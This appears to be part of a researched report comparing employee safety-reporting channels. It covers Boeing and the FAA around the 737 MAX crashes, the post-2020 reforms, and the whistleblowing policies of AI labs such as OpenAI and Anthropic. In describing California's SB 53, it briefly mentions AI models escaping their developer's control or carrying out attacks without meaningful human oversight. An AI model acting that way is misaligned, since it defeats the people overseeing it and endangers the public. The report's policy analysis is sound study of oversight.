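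| December 2015 | An authorized representative, asking whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | E-mail inside Boeing | Boeing kept the single-sensor design |
| June 2016 | An authorized representative, asking about repeated activation and faulty sensor data after a test flight | E-mails to colleagues | A colleague wrote that MCAS would shut down if the data were faulty. Boeing found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments |
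| June 2016 | Another engineer, asking whether repeated activation was a safety issue | E-mail to a colleague | The colleague did not think so |
| June and July 2018 | Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory | E-mail to the general manager of the 737 program, then a meeting | Boeing went on increasing production |

None of these warnings went through a dedicated speak-up channel. Boeing's Speak Up program came later.

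### Warnings that named the fatal flaw

The representative's questions in June 2016 came closest to predicting the crashes. During a test flight, MCAS had repeatedly worked against the pilot's attempts to adjust the stabilizer. The representative asked whether airline pilots could cope with this and what would happen if the sensor data were wrong. Boeing's test pilots in particular discounted these concerns. On the fatal flights, wrong sensor data caused MCAS to activate repeatedly.

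The answer about faulty data was false, since MCAS did not shut down on either flight. The colleague who answered the engineer's question about repeated activation did not consider it a safety matter, but added that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the stabilizer far out of position. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee noted that this happened on both aircraft.

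Hindsight makes these warnings look stronger than they were. They were questions, and in the exchanges the committee quoted, nobody demanded that Boeing redesign MCAS or delay certification. The December 2015 message was a question about whether the software checked the sensor data. A careful engineer might ask the same about many systems that turn out to be sound. A reader in 2016 would have seen it among the many other messages a large aircraft program produces.

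The simulator result is also limited evidence, because it was one pilot's reaction time, recorded more than three years before Boeing made MCAS stronger. But he was a test pilot, and he took more than 10 seconds to react and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing therefore had reason to expect that some airline pilots would take as long, especially if they did not know MCAS existed. The later redesign made the result more important and should have prompted new tests.

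The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved the redesign in March 2016. He told the committee he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the 2012 test had gone badly. He said he relied on the advice of the program's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

### Warnings about other matters

A synthetic airspeed system computes an aircraft's speed to check against the measured speed. Boeing had installed one on its 787. The engineer who proposed it for the MAX wanted a better check on the aircraft's instruments and did not identify a flaw in MCAS. The system might have helped the crews recognize false readings, but it would not have stopped MCAS unless Boeing had also linked the two. The managers' reasons are still damaging because they included a possible requirement for simulator training, which has no bearing on whether the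 system would have made the aircraft safer.

In June 2018, Pierson wrote that schedule pressure was harming quality at the factory in Renton, Washington, and that "all my internal warning bells are going off". He said he was hesitant, for the first time in his life, to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. The general manager, Scott Campbell, met him five weeks later. Pierson told him the military would halt production over problems like these. By Pierson's account, Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

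The Lion Air aircraft crashed three months after that meeting. Pierson may well have been right about the factory, but the crashes are poor evidence that he was. He feared that poor workmanship would cause a crash, but MCAS worked as Boeing had designed it. The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a used part that a Florida repair company had rebuilt and a mechanic had installed the day before the crash. Halting the factory would have kept some aircraft out of service for longer without changing their software.

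### What the FAA did and did not hear

The committee found four matters that authorized representatives knew about and, as far as its records show, did not report to the FAA:

- In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. The minutes warned that calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".
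- At least four representatives knew about the slow reaction in the simulator.
- The representative who asked about repeated activation in 2016 did not take the concern to the FAA after colleagues had dismissed it.
- In 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. A representative accepted a plan to wait until 2020 to fix it. Boeing delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault before the Lion Air crash.

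The representatives generally had no specific duty to pass on such concerns. Congress addressed this gap in a law after the crashes. Boeing's procedures also discouraged representatives from raising concerns with the FAA. An international panel of aviation regulators found that they could contact the FAA office only on narrow technical questions about how to show compliance. In February 2016, one representative wrote in an internal e-mail of a "crisis in confidence" because nobody could be sure that the FAA understood what it was accepting.

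The FAA's test pilots did know that Boeing had made MCAS stronger, because they took part in the flight tests, but they did not tell the FAA office responsible for pilot training. On March 30, 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, that office had agreed to remove MCAS from the manual. It learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. As with the close calls near Washington, different offices had parts of the evidence and nobody combined them.

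### The survey on undue pressure

In November 2016, a few months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives. Among respondents, 39 percent perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, said they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

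The percentages cover only those of the 1,500 representatives who answered. Representatives with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and the most fearful less likely. Respondents who perceived potential pressure also did not necessarily change a safety decision because of it. Even so, the second figure should have worried Boeing. The FAA depended on these employees to tell it about problems, and more than a quarter of respondents feared the consequences of reporting pressure on themselves.

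The FAA had dealt with this conflict before. A settlement with Boeing that took effect in January 2016 barred the two most senior people in the delegated program from advocating for the company. In November 2018 the FAA opened a formal compliance action over undue pressure, and it issued letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020. In a July 2020 letter, the leaders of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) urged the agency to pursue the investigations vigorously.

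### FAA specialists whose managers overruled them

Even a representative who reached the FAA might have failed, because the agency's managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists. The clearest case on the MAX involved the cable that controls the rudder, which fragments from a broken engine can cut. In 1989, engine fragments disabled the controls of a DC-10, which crashed in Sioux City, Iowa, killing 112 people.

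In 2016 at least six FAA specialists refused to endorse a plan to approve the MAX without changing the cable's design. Under a formal dissent process, the FAA convened an independent panel of other engineers and managers to review the technical dispute. The panel agreed with the specialists in January 2017, as did the board overseeing the review. At least 18 FAA officials had now recommended against the plan. The responsible manager replied that the agency had followed its rules and procedures, and closed the matter without addressing the specialists' argument.

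Two other disputes concerned the 787:

| Subject | What specialists advised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium batteries | An FAA engineer proposed enclosing them in steel | Managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who did not require it. After fire and smoke on two aircraft in January 2013, the FAA grounded the fleet and mandated steel containers |
| Copper foil protecting the wings from lightning | The FAA's Boeing office rejected its removal in February 2019 | Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil |

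Managers have the right to overrule specialists, who can be too cautious. Later events supported the engineer's view on the batteries. The MAX crashes did not involve the rudder cable or the lightning foil, so they do not show who was right about either.

Such decisions can persuade staff that speaking up is pointless. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff that ended in February 2020, 49 percent of respondents believed safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34 percent cited fear of retribution as a reason for not reporting them. Only a quarter of the staff responded, and 69 percent of those who did said they were comfortable reporting safety issues.

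The FAA also failed to act fully on its own warning between the two crashes. In December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A year later Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee he was not familiar with the details of the analysis.

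### Boeing's answer and the case for delegation

Boeing denied that it had hidden MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, it said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS and had explicitly called it new. It also said it had told regulators about the wider operating range. Boeing argued that the team at the 2013 meeting had decided to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that the minutes of that meeting recorded a recommendation to use the name internally and describe the system to outsiders as part of Speed Trim.

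Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said the company had left MCAS out of the manual to avoid giving pilots more information than they needed. Another executive later acknowledged that pilots wanted more information. Boeing said it had not been required to give the FAA the documents that recorded the slow reaction.

The FAA's draft review after the Lion Air crash partly supports Boeing, because it found gaps in the information the company had supplied about MCAS but no violation of the rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, since an aircraft that complied with them had crashed twice in five months. Boeing may have met its legal duties and still withheld a test result that the FAA needed.

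After the crashes, the Transportation Secretary appointed a committee to review certification, and it reported in January 2020. It held that even when the FAA delegates certification work, the manufacturer remains responsible for showing that its aircraft complies, and the FAA for deciding whether it does. It also found that communication about the MAX had been fragmented in some cases, and that nobody had been required to assess the risk of the aircraft as a whole.

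This is a reasonable defense of delegation in principle. With 24 engineers, the FAA office could not have checked every part of every Boeing aircraft, and trying to might have left less time for MCAS. Ending delegation would not have helped with the rudder cable, because FAA staff handled that dispute themselves. But the defense holds only if the FAA knows enough to decide which work to keep for itself. The international panel thought that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required a separate study, which would likely have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' controls.

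### Where each warning stopped

| Warning | Step that failed |
|---|---|
| Slow reaction in the simulator, 2012 | Reaching someone with the power to stop the work. Neither Teal nor the FAA knew of it when they approved the design |
| Synthetic airspeed, 2013 | Judgment on technical merits. Managers decided on cost and training |
| Reliance on one sensor, 2015 | Reaching someone with power. Teal did not know about the single sensor |
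| Faulty data and repeated activation, 2016 | Technical judgment first, because one answer was wrong and others too narrow. The concerns then stayed below Teal and the FAA |
| Factory quality, 2018 | Action. Pierson reached the general manager, but production continued to rise |
| Rudder cable, 2016 to 2017 | Action. The technical review supported the specialists, and a manager set it aside |

The first step, voicing the concern, succeeded in every case. The fifth is harder to judge, because the e-mails do not show whether the people who wrote them feared for their careers. The people who asked about MCAS in June 2016 received replies within days. If an employee concerns program had been judged by its response time, those exchanges would have counted as successes.

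## 2019 to 2026: Boeing's new channels and the rules that followed the crashes

In 2019, after the second 737 MAX crash, Boeing launched Speak Up, an internal website where employees can report safety and quality concerns. In December 2020, Congress banned supervisors at airplane manufacturers from interfering with authorized representatives, the company employees who do certification work for the FAA. Soon after takeoff on January 5, 2024, a 737 MAX lost a door plug, which fills the opening for an unused exit.

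The following month, an expert review that Congress had ordered found that Boeing employees were confused about how to report concerns and some hesitated because they feared retaliation. Boeing says that Speak Up reports nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, and takes this as a sign of growing trust.

### How Speak Up handles a report

Employees can use Speak Up to report concerns about products, workplace safety, ethics or production quality, confidentially or anonymously. Much of the current procedure dates from 2024, according to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). Boeing no longer assigns a report to the direct manager of the person who wrote it. People who file reports can track their status on a private dashboard, and employees can see data on how many reports come in and what happens to them.

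Boeing says the new rule ensures that a third party evaluates and resolves each report. But as Boeing describes it, the rule excludes only the direct manager, and a manager one level higher may also have a stake in the outcome. In a nuclear plant's ECP, the investigator works outside the chain of command.

Speak Up reports go into Boeing's safety management system (SMS), a company-wide procedure for finding hazards, assessing the risks and checking that the fixes work. The heads of Boeing's three main businesses regularly review safety risks and decide which to take to the chief executive, according to Boeing's *2026 Global Sustainability Report* (2026). A board committee created in 2019 oversees product safety. Warnings now have a route to the top of the company, which the questions about MCAS lacked, but managers still choose which ones to pass on.

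Since 2022, authorized representatives have also been able to take work-related concerns to an ombudsperson, who reports to the board committee twice a year.

### What the 2020 law changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act gave employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers federal whistleblower protection similar to what airline employees already had. A separate law had protected whistleblowers in the nuclear industry since 1978.

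The act also makes it illegal for a supervisor at a company that builds large airplanes to interfere with an authorized representative. The FAA can fine a supervisor for each violation, and representatives must report interference promptly, according to PolicyRisk's *Interference with the Duties of Organization Designation Authorization Unit Members*. The text of the law, which FindLaw publishes under the same title, defines interference in two ways:

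- "blatant or egregious" statements or behavior, such as threats, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence the representative improperly
- other duties that conflict with the representative's work for the FAA.

The first part covers a manager who shouts at a representative to sign a form. It may not cover a manager who says nothing and later gives the representative a poor appraisal or duller assignments. The representative could challenge that as retaliation, but would then have to address the manager's motive.

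Another part of the act required the FAA to make manufacturers run an SMS. Airlines had been under the same requirement since 2015. When the FAA asked manufacturers about the idea in 2009, Boeing replied that it expected the benefits to its own safety and compliance "to be small" and preferred voluntary adoption. The FAA proposed the rule in January 2023 and finalized it in 2024. The rule requires manufacturers to have a confidential system through which employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal.

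Boeing already had such a channel. In 2020 the FAA also accepted the voluntary safety management system in Boeing's commercial airplane business as meeting the intent of FAA standards. By the time of the 2024 expert review, Boeing therefore already had, on paper, most of what the new rule would require.

### Seven whistleblowers and the Senate

In December 2021 the Democratic staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published the *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*. It draws on written statements from seven people who agreed to be named and on repeated interviews with them. They had worked at the FAA, Boeing or the engine maker GE. One was Ed Pierson, who had warned in 2018 about conditions at the 737 factory.

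Several people described managers ignoring engineers' warnings. Martin Bickeboeller, a senior Boeing engineer, said that neither the company nor the FAA had adequately dealt with his warnings about suppliers to the 787. Richard Kucera, formerly of GE, said he had to check engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass. His dual role seems to fit the law's second definition of interference, but the ban on interference by supervisors applies to companies that build large airplanes, so it may not cover an engine maker.

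The committee also criticized the FAA for missing deadlines set by the new law. It said the Seattle office overseeing Boeing was still short of engineers and that the agency had not finished a required review of its staffing.

The accounts of the seven people who sought out a Senate committee help show how warnings failed, and some helped the committee draft the 2020 law. But they cannot show how common such experiences were. Finding out whether ordinary employees trusted their reporting channels required asking people who had not complained.

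### What the expert panel found

The 2020 law required an outside review of manufacturers' safety culture. The review panel, which included specialists from NASA and the FAA, worked from March 2023 to February 2024. According to the *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published by the FAA, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analyzed seven surveys by the company and two of its unions. It also held over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with Boeing and FAA staff. The panel spoke with people at Boeing ranging from line workers to a board member, either online or at one of six sites.

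The panel made 27 findings. Those about speaking up include:

- **Confusion.** Employees did not understand which reporting system to use or when. The panel itself could not identify a clear and consistent channel within the commercial airplane business.
- **Anonymity.** Interviewees did not trust Speak Up to keep reports anonymous.
- **Investigation.** Managers who set pay and decided promotions might also investigate safety reports, including ones from their own part of the company. Some employees hesitated to report for fear of retaliation.
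- **Feedback.** Boeing did not consistently tell people what had happened to their reports.
- **Informal reports.** Employees preferred to tell their managers, but the panel could not verify that Boeing recorded and resolved those concerns systematically.

The last finding matters most for judging Speak Up, because a company with a good reporting website can still lose most warnings if people keep raising them in conversation and nobody writes them down. On the MAX, employees had e-mailed colleagues their questions about MCAS, and nobody passed the answers on.

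Boeing had moved authorized representatives under different supervisors, which the panel thought reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But in practice some engineers still answered to their old supervisors, and managers could still affect the representatives' salaries and furlough rankings. Some representatives who had raised concerns about interference said their managers began to treat them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for.

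The panel also heard that FAA managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled the agency's own oversight team and the representatives, without consulting either group. These cases resemble the earlier disputes over the rudder cable and the 787.

The method has weaknesses. The report rarely gives numbers, so "some employees" could mean five people or fifty. Boeing arranged the logistics for the interviews, and some interviewees mentioned a briefing from its lawyers beforehand. This could have made people more guarded and led the panel to understate their fear. But three kinds of evidence pointed to many of the same problems, and the panel also credited Boeing with improvements, such as a program that trains volunteers to teach colleagues about safety.

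Panel members testified to the Senate that April. About 95 percent of employees said they did not know who Boeing's chief safety officer was, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. The FAA administrator cut Boeing's deadline for an action plan from six months to 90 days, according to the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Boeing reported in 2025 that all its actions in response were complete or substantially underway.

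### The door plug and the rise in reports

The door plug came off while the panel was finishing its work. The FAA then found hundreds of violations of quality rules at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, and at a supplier's factory in Kansas. These findings support Pierson's concern about the Renton factory better than the MAX crashes do, although they came more than five years after he raised it.

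Boeing urged employees to use Speak Up and trained about 160,000 of them to recognize and report hazards. It has published three comparisons:

| Period | Compared with | Speak Up reports |
|---|---|---|
| January and February 2024 | Same months of 2023 | Up more than 500% |
| All of 2024 | All of 2023 | Up 220% |
| 2025 | 2023 | "Nearly quadrupled" |

The first figure comes from Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) and the last from the company's current safety page. For every 100 reports Boeing received in 2023, it received 320 in 2024 and nearly 400 in 2025. Most of the growth came in 2024, the year of the door plug blowout, and reports rose by less than 25 percent in 2025.

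The jump in Speak Up reports shows that more employees knew about the channel and thought it worth using, or that the same employees used it more often. Either is better than employees avoiding the channel, and more reports give Boeing more chances to find hazards, whatever the reporters' motives.

Boeing says the increase reflects "growing trust in the process". Other explanations fit the figures at least as well. Radical Compliance's *Boeing's Report on Speakup Culture* suggests the door plug accident was partly responsible because it pushed management to improve internal reporting. The accident may also have made employees more alert to defects. Some may have begun filing concerns they used to mention to a manager, which would raise the total without revealing new hazards. The timing also counts against Boeing's explanation, because the sharpest rise came in the two months when the panel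 was completing a report about distrust of Speak Up.

The rise is hard to interpret because it is given in percentages without counts. Boeing says only that Speak Up has received "thousands of submissions" since 2019. It gives more detail about its ethics office, which received 4,624 requests for investigation in the year to October 2025. Of these, 3,324 contained enough information to investigate, and Boeing reported a substantiation rate of 42 percent.

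Similar figures for Speak Up would help show whether reports increased because employees trusted the channel more or because of publicity. If trust grew, a smaller share of reports should be anonymous and more people should use the channel a second time. The share of reports that investigators confirm would show whether the extra reports were as well founded as the earlier ones, a comparison NRC staff could make at Millstone. Boeing would also need to publish how long repairs take.

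### Employees who said Boeing punished them

In April 2024 the engineers' union, SPEEA, complained to the National Labor Relations Board about the treatment of two authorized representatives. Fortune (2024) reported that the two had argued with supervisors for six months over company practices, and that Boeing eventually re-evaluated the engineering work. The union said both then received "identical" negative performance reviews, which affect raises, promotions and layoffs.

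The engineers, who had a direct role in the FAA's oversight, had been reluctant to use Speak Up because they thought the company would not listen. Boeing answered that it had "zero tolerance for retaliation" and that the allegations were unsubstantiated. The union's director, Ray Goforth, replied that Boeing had hidden its report on the matter from the FAA and failed to share it with the union, according to a second article by Fortune (2024). Identical reviews of two people are suspicious, but they do not prove the manager's motive. That spring, Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, also said the company had retaliated against him.

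Two lawsuits in 2026 made similar accusations:

- A former manager at Wisk Aero, a Boeing subsidiary developing a self-flying air taxi, alleged that the company cut software testing the FAA required in order to meet a deadline, and fired the manager for reporting it internally (Popa (2026), in *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit*).
- A senior pilot alleged that Boeing's human resources department forwarded his confidential complaint to the manager it was about, and that Boeing fired him weeks later (Romero (2026), in *Boeing fires senior pilot weeks after he reports manager to HR*).

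The pilot's complaint went to human resources, not Speak Up, and may not have concerned safety. But employees who hear about the case may not make that distinction when deciding whether to trust a promise of confidentiality. Both lawsuits give only the employee's side. Boeing says on its safety page that it does not retaliate against employees for speaking up, but no company with about 182,000 workers can be certain of that.

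### Fines for pressure on representatives

The FAA (2020) proposed fines of $1.25 million for alleged pressure on authorized representatives at Boeing's South Carolina plant. It alleged that some representatives had reported to managers outside the approved structure, and that other managers had pressured or interfered with them in 2018 and 2019. In a second case, it alleged that representatives were pressured in February 2020 over the inspection of a 787. The FAA found that the representatives had done their duty anyway.

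Boeing settled both cases for $1.21 million (FAA, 2021). It also had to pay $5.4 million for failing to keep promises it made in a 2015 settlement. In a settlement agreement, Boeing accepted that interference by its managers undermines the FAA's oversight and the public's confidence in its aircraft (FAA, 2022).

The FAA (2025) found that, within three years, a Boeing employee had again pressured a representative to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The representative had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The agency proposed fines of $3,139,319 for this and many other violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including those connected with the door plug.

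The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority, but the $3.1 million fine equals about 18 minutes of Boeing's 2025 revenue. Tolomia reports in *Boeing Paid $3.1M FAA Safety Fine Without Public Disclosure* that Boeing paid in full in January 2026, and that the public learned of this only when the FAA confirmed it to Reuters that September. Boeing could easily have announced the payment, which would have shown employees that pressuring a representative has consequences.

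It is encouraging that representatives resisted in these cases and that the FAA found out. But these are also the cases most likely to come to light, because when a representative gives in to pressure and signs, the aircraft's paperwork looks normal.

### An ASAP for the factory

Boeing decides what to do with each report made through Speak Up, its internal channel. In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), the FAA and the union also help decide. The expert panel learned that Boeing, the FAA and the machinists' union had an ASAP in Washington state, but that not every Boeing site had one covering machinists, engineers and non-union staff. It recommended extending the program to all sites.

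If a mechanic reports forgetting to replace a part, the company cannot quietly drop the report, because two other organizations have seen it.

An ASAP would similarly help an engineer who made a calculation error. It offers less to an engineer who thinks a manager's decision is unsafe and needs a technical review rather than forgiveness. But an FAA member on the committee would at least hear about the disagreement, which did not happen with the questions about MCAS.

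### Whether trust has improved

In 2021, 35 percent of the authorized representatives the FAA surveyed raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence (Levin, *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*). In a later survey, many felt less pressure than before, but nearly 25 percent still feared retaliation for raising safety concerns (Broderick, *Survey Flags Concerns Within Boeing's FAA Designees*). Mike Dostert, a retired FAA engineer and one of the seven Senate whistleblowers, told The Spokesman-Review that this was "a terrible result" after all that had happened.

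Boeing has since reported a narrower measure, the share of representatives who say they perceived interference directed at them in the past 12 months. It fell from 13.9 percent in 2022 to 12.1 percent in 2023 and 8.9 percent in 2024. An outside company ran the 2024 survey under FAA oversight, and 67 percent of more than 900 Boeing representatives responded. This is better evidence than the number of Speak Up reports, because the survey also reached people who had never reported anything. Even so, 8.9 percent of respondents is more than 50 people, and someone can fear retaliation without having experienced interference.

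Boeing published no percentage for 2025 on its safety page. It said perceptions had improved significantly between 2022 and 2025, which would be true even if they had stopped improving after 2024. The response rate fell to 62 percent.

The wider workforce was less positive after the door plug blowout. Gulf News reported that when Boeing surveyed about 2,100 workers in May 2024, fewer than half of frontline manufacturing staff said schedule pressure had not lowered their team's standards. A company-wide survey in early 2025 found that only 42 percent of employees had confidence in senior leaders. Airways reported that employees also found it difficult to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

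Nine months later, employees were more positive on every question the first survey had asked, according to Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026). The share who were proud to work there rose from 67 to 79 percent. They still wanted leaders to be more visible, to listen and to act. Boeing's announcement gave no figure for fear of retaliation, and pride is a poor substitute because employees who are proud of the aircraft can still be afraid of a supervisor.

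Boeing is now raising production, which will increase schedule pressure. In November 2026 its chief safety officer, Don Ruhmann, told a conference in Montreal that employees must feel heard, respected and above all protected if they are to keep reporting concerns. He warned against relying only on dashboards and reports, because difficult information usually comes out first on the factory floor (*Boeing-Sicherheitschef will Beschäftigte beim Melden von Bedenken schützen*). The expert panel had found that employees would rather tell a manager than use Speak Up, so much still depends on how managers respond.

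## 2024 to 2026: the channels AI labs have built

In April 2024 OpenAI opened the Integrity Line, which lets staff report concerns anonymously at any hour. By January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both published policies on reporting safety problems, and California had passed a law requiring the largest AI labs to run an anonymous reporting channel. In October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and say the way OpenAI handled the dismissals has made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

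### How the policies became public

About a month after the Integrity Line opened, OpenAI's exit paperwork caused a scandal. The company had made departing employees sign a broad promise of silence or give up equity they had already earned, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Those who signed could never criticize OpenAI, even over facts that were already public. OpenAI apologized and promised to drop the terms. That October it became the first leading lab to publish its reporting policy, a three-page document.

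A 13-page version replaced it in January 2026. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, had reviewed the first version and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that the new version at least partly addresses eight of them, though OpenAI said it had started the revision before it received them. When it published the new text, OpenAI (2026) repeated that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

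Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, welcomed that it had acted without a scandal or direct pressure from regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. But California's law, then less than three months old, had already given Anthropic a legal reason to improve its channel. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments. Koch also told Transformer that an AI company he did not name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish their policies.

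### How OpenAI handles a safety concern

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company. It separates misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, from "AI Safety Concerns", such as a gap in testing or a failure to follow OpenAI's safety framework. An intentional violation of a safety policy counts as misconduct, so how OpenAI classifies a breach can depend on whether it was intentional.

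The classification matters because OpenAI makes firmer promises about misconduct reports than about safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it, and normally sends an update within 30 days. After some cases, including those about retaliation, it may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days later. For a safety concern, it promises only that its Compliance team will follow up and tell the reporter when the review has ended.

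OpenAI's compliance staff review safety concerns with subject experts, which the company does not consider a formal investigation. They check whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. Such a review might have alerted the officials who approved the Challenger launch to the engineers' objection. It would help less when the right people have the facts and judge them badly, as NASA headquarters did with the O-ring damage in 1985.

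Compliance decides whether to take a concern to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI found no way to appeal the outcome and no direct route to the board committee. A NASA engineer, by contrast, can take a formal dissent as far as the head of the agency.

One strength of OpenAI's Integrity Line is anonymity. OpenAI says it cannot see the technical data that would identify someone who reports anonymously. The company and that person can still exchange messages through the line, which is the kind of arrangement the NRC favors.

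OpenAI's ban on retaliation covers even subtle harm, such as isolating someone, but not "honest feedback or performance management". Managers need to be able to criticize the work of people who have raised concerns, but the NRC lists a poor appraisal as one way employers retaliate. Under OpenAI's policy, an employee who received one after raising a concern would have to argue that it was not honest.

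### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy covers only suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic said it handled other violations under separate policies, which it had not published. Employees, board members and, apparently, outside research partners can use the channel.

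Anthropic's staff can report anonymously through a platform run by another company. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern the officer's behavior. The officer will probably understand a technical complaint quickly and be able to get the problem fixed. But the officer also oversees the framework, so a report that Anthropic is not following it may reflect badly on the officer. A nuclear plant's employee concerns program would give such a concern to an investigator outside the chain of command.

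Anthropic also promised to keep monitoring how well it follows the policy and to have this reviewed internally and externally. AIWI called this a first among the leading labs and noted that Anthropic had once shared some informal information about the channel's use during a review with METR. However, none of the six labs in AIWI's *AI Companies* published regular figures on reports received, problems fixed or what happened to the people who reported them. Boeing at least publishes percentage changes in the number of Speak Up reports.

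AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know about or understand their company's system. One person it surveyed expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using official channels. AIWI gives no sample size, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity may be warier than their colleagues. But the FAA's expert panel found similar confusion and fear at Boeing.

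### Ratings that are already out of date

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, scored eight companies' reporting policies in November 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) marked individual items as high as 10. The five highest-scoring companies were:

| Company | Overall average | Range of people protected | Access to the policy |
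|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.9 | 10 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 3 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 10 | 0 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 2 | 0 |

The top three companies had almost the same score, but for different reasons. OpenAI's policy was public but protected too few kinds of people. Anthropic protected more people, under a policy that was not public. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic had described its policy in answers to the institute's survey, so part of its score rests on its own account.

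Google's first place also seems inconsistent with a Dutch evaluation, cited by AIWI, that ranked its whistleblowing system in the bottom three of more than 70 companies. The two studies may have used different criteria, and neither measured whether problems raised through the channels were fixed.

Anthropic published its policy the month after the ratings appeared, and OpenAI rewrote its own the month after that. Constantin reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework after the Hugging Face break-in. In July, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall and moved xAI from fourth to seventh. Those grades combine six areas of safety, so they cannot show whether reporting channels had improved.

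### What California's law protects

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company that trains the largest models may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting either of two things:

- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk
- a violation of the act, which among other things requires large labs to follow their own published safety frameworks.

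The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

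This leaves gaps. The Institute for Law & AI, writing about an earlier draft, gave the example of a model that helps terrorists make conventional explosives. The final text does not cover that danger either, no matter how many people it threatens.

"Covered employees" are those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but an engineer who discovers a danger while repairing a server may not. An older California law protects all employees who report a legal violation, so the engineer could safely report that the company had skipped a test its framework required. If the framework did not require the test, the engineer may have no protection under either statute, so vague frameworks are a problem for employees as well as regulators.

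The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Because it covers reports to managers, it avoids the gap that Congress had to close for nuclear workers in 1992. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

Labs with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. An employee who uses it must receive monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, the lab must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in a report. Managers therefore cannot keep a report from the board by deciding they have settled the matter.

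The act does not specify who should investigate. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends a channel independent of executives and company lawyers, ideally under the board. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not commit it to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports, although the company may provide both in practice.

| | OpenAI's policy on safety concerns | Minimum under SB 53 | Nuclear plant's ECP |
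|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Anyone working for the company | Employees responsible for managing critical safety risks | Employees and contractors |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Who looks into it | Compliance, with subject experts | The company chooses | Investigators outside the chain of command |
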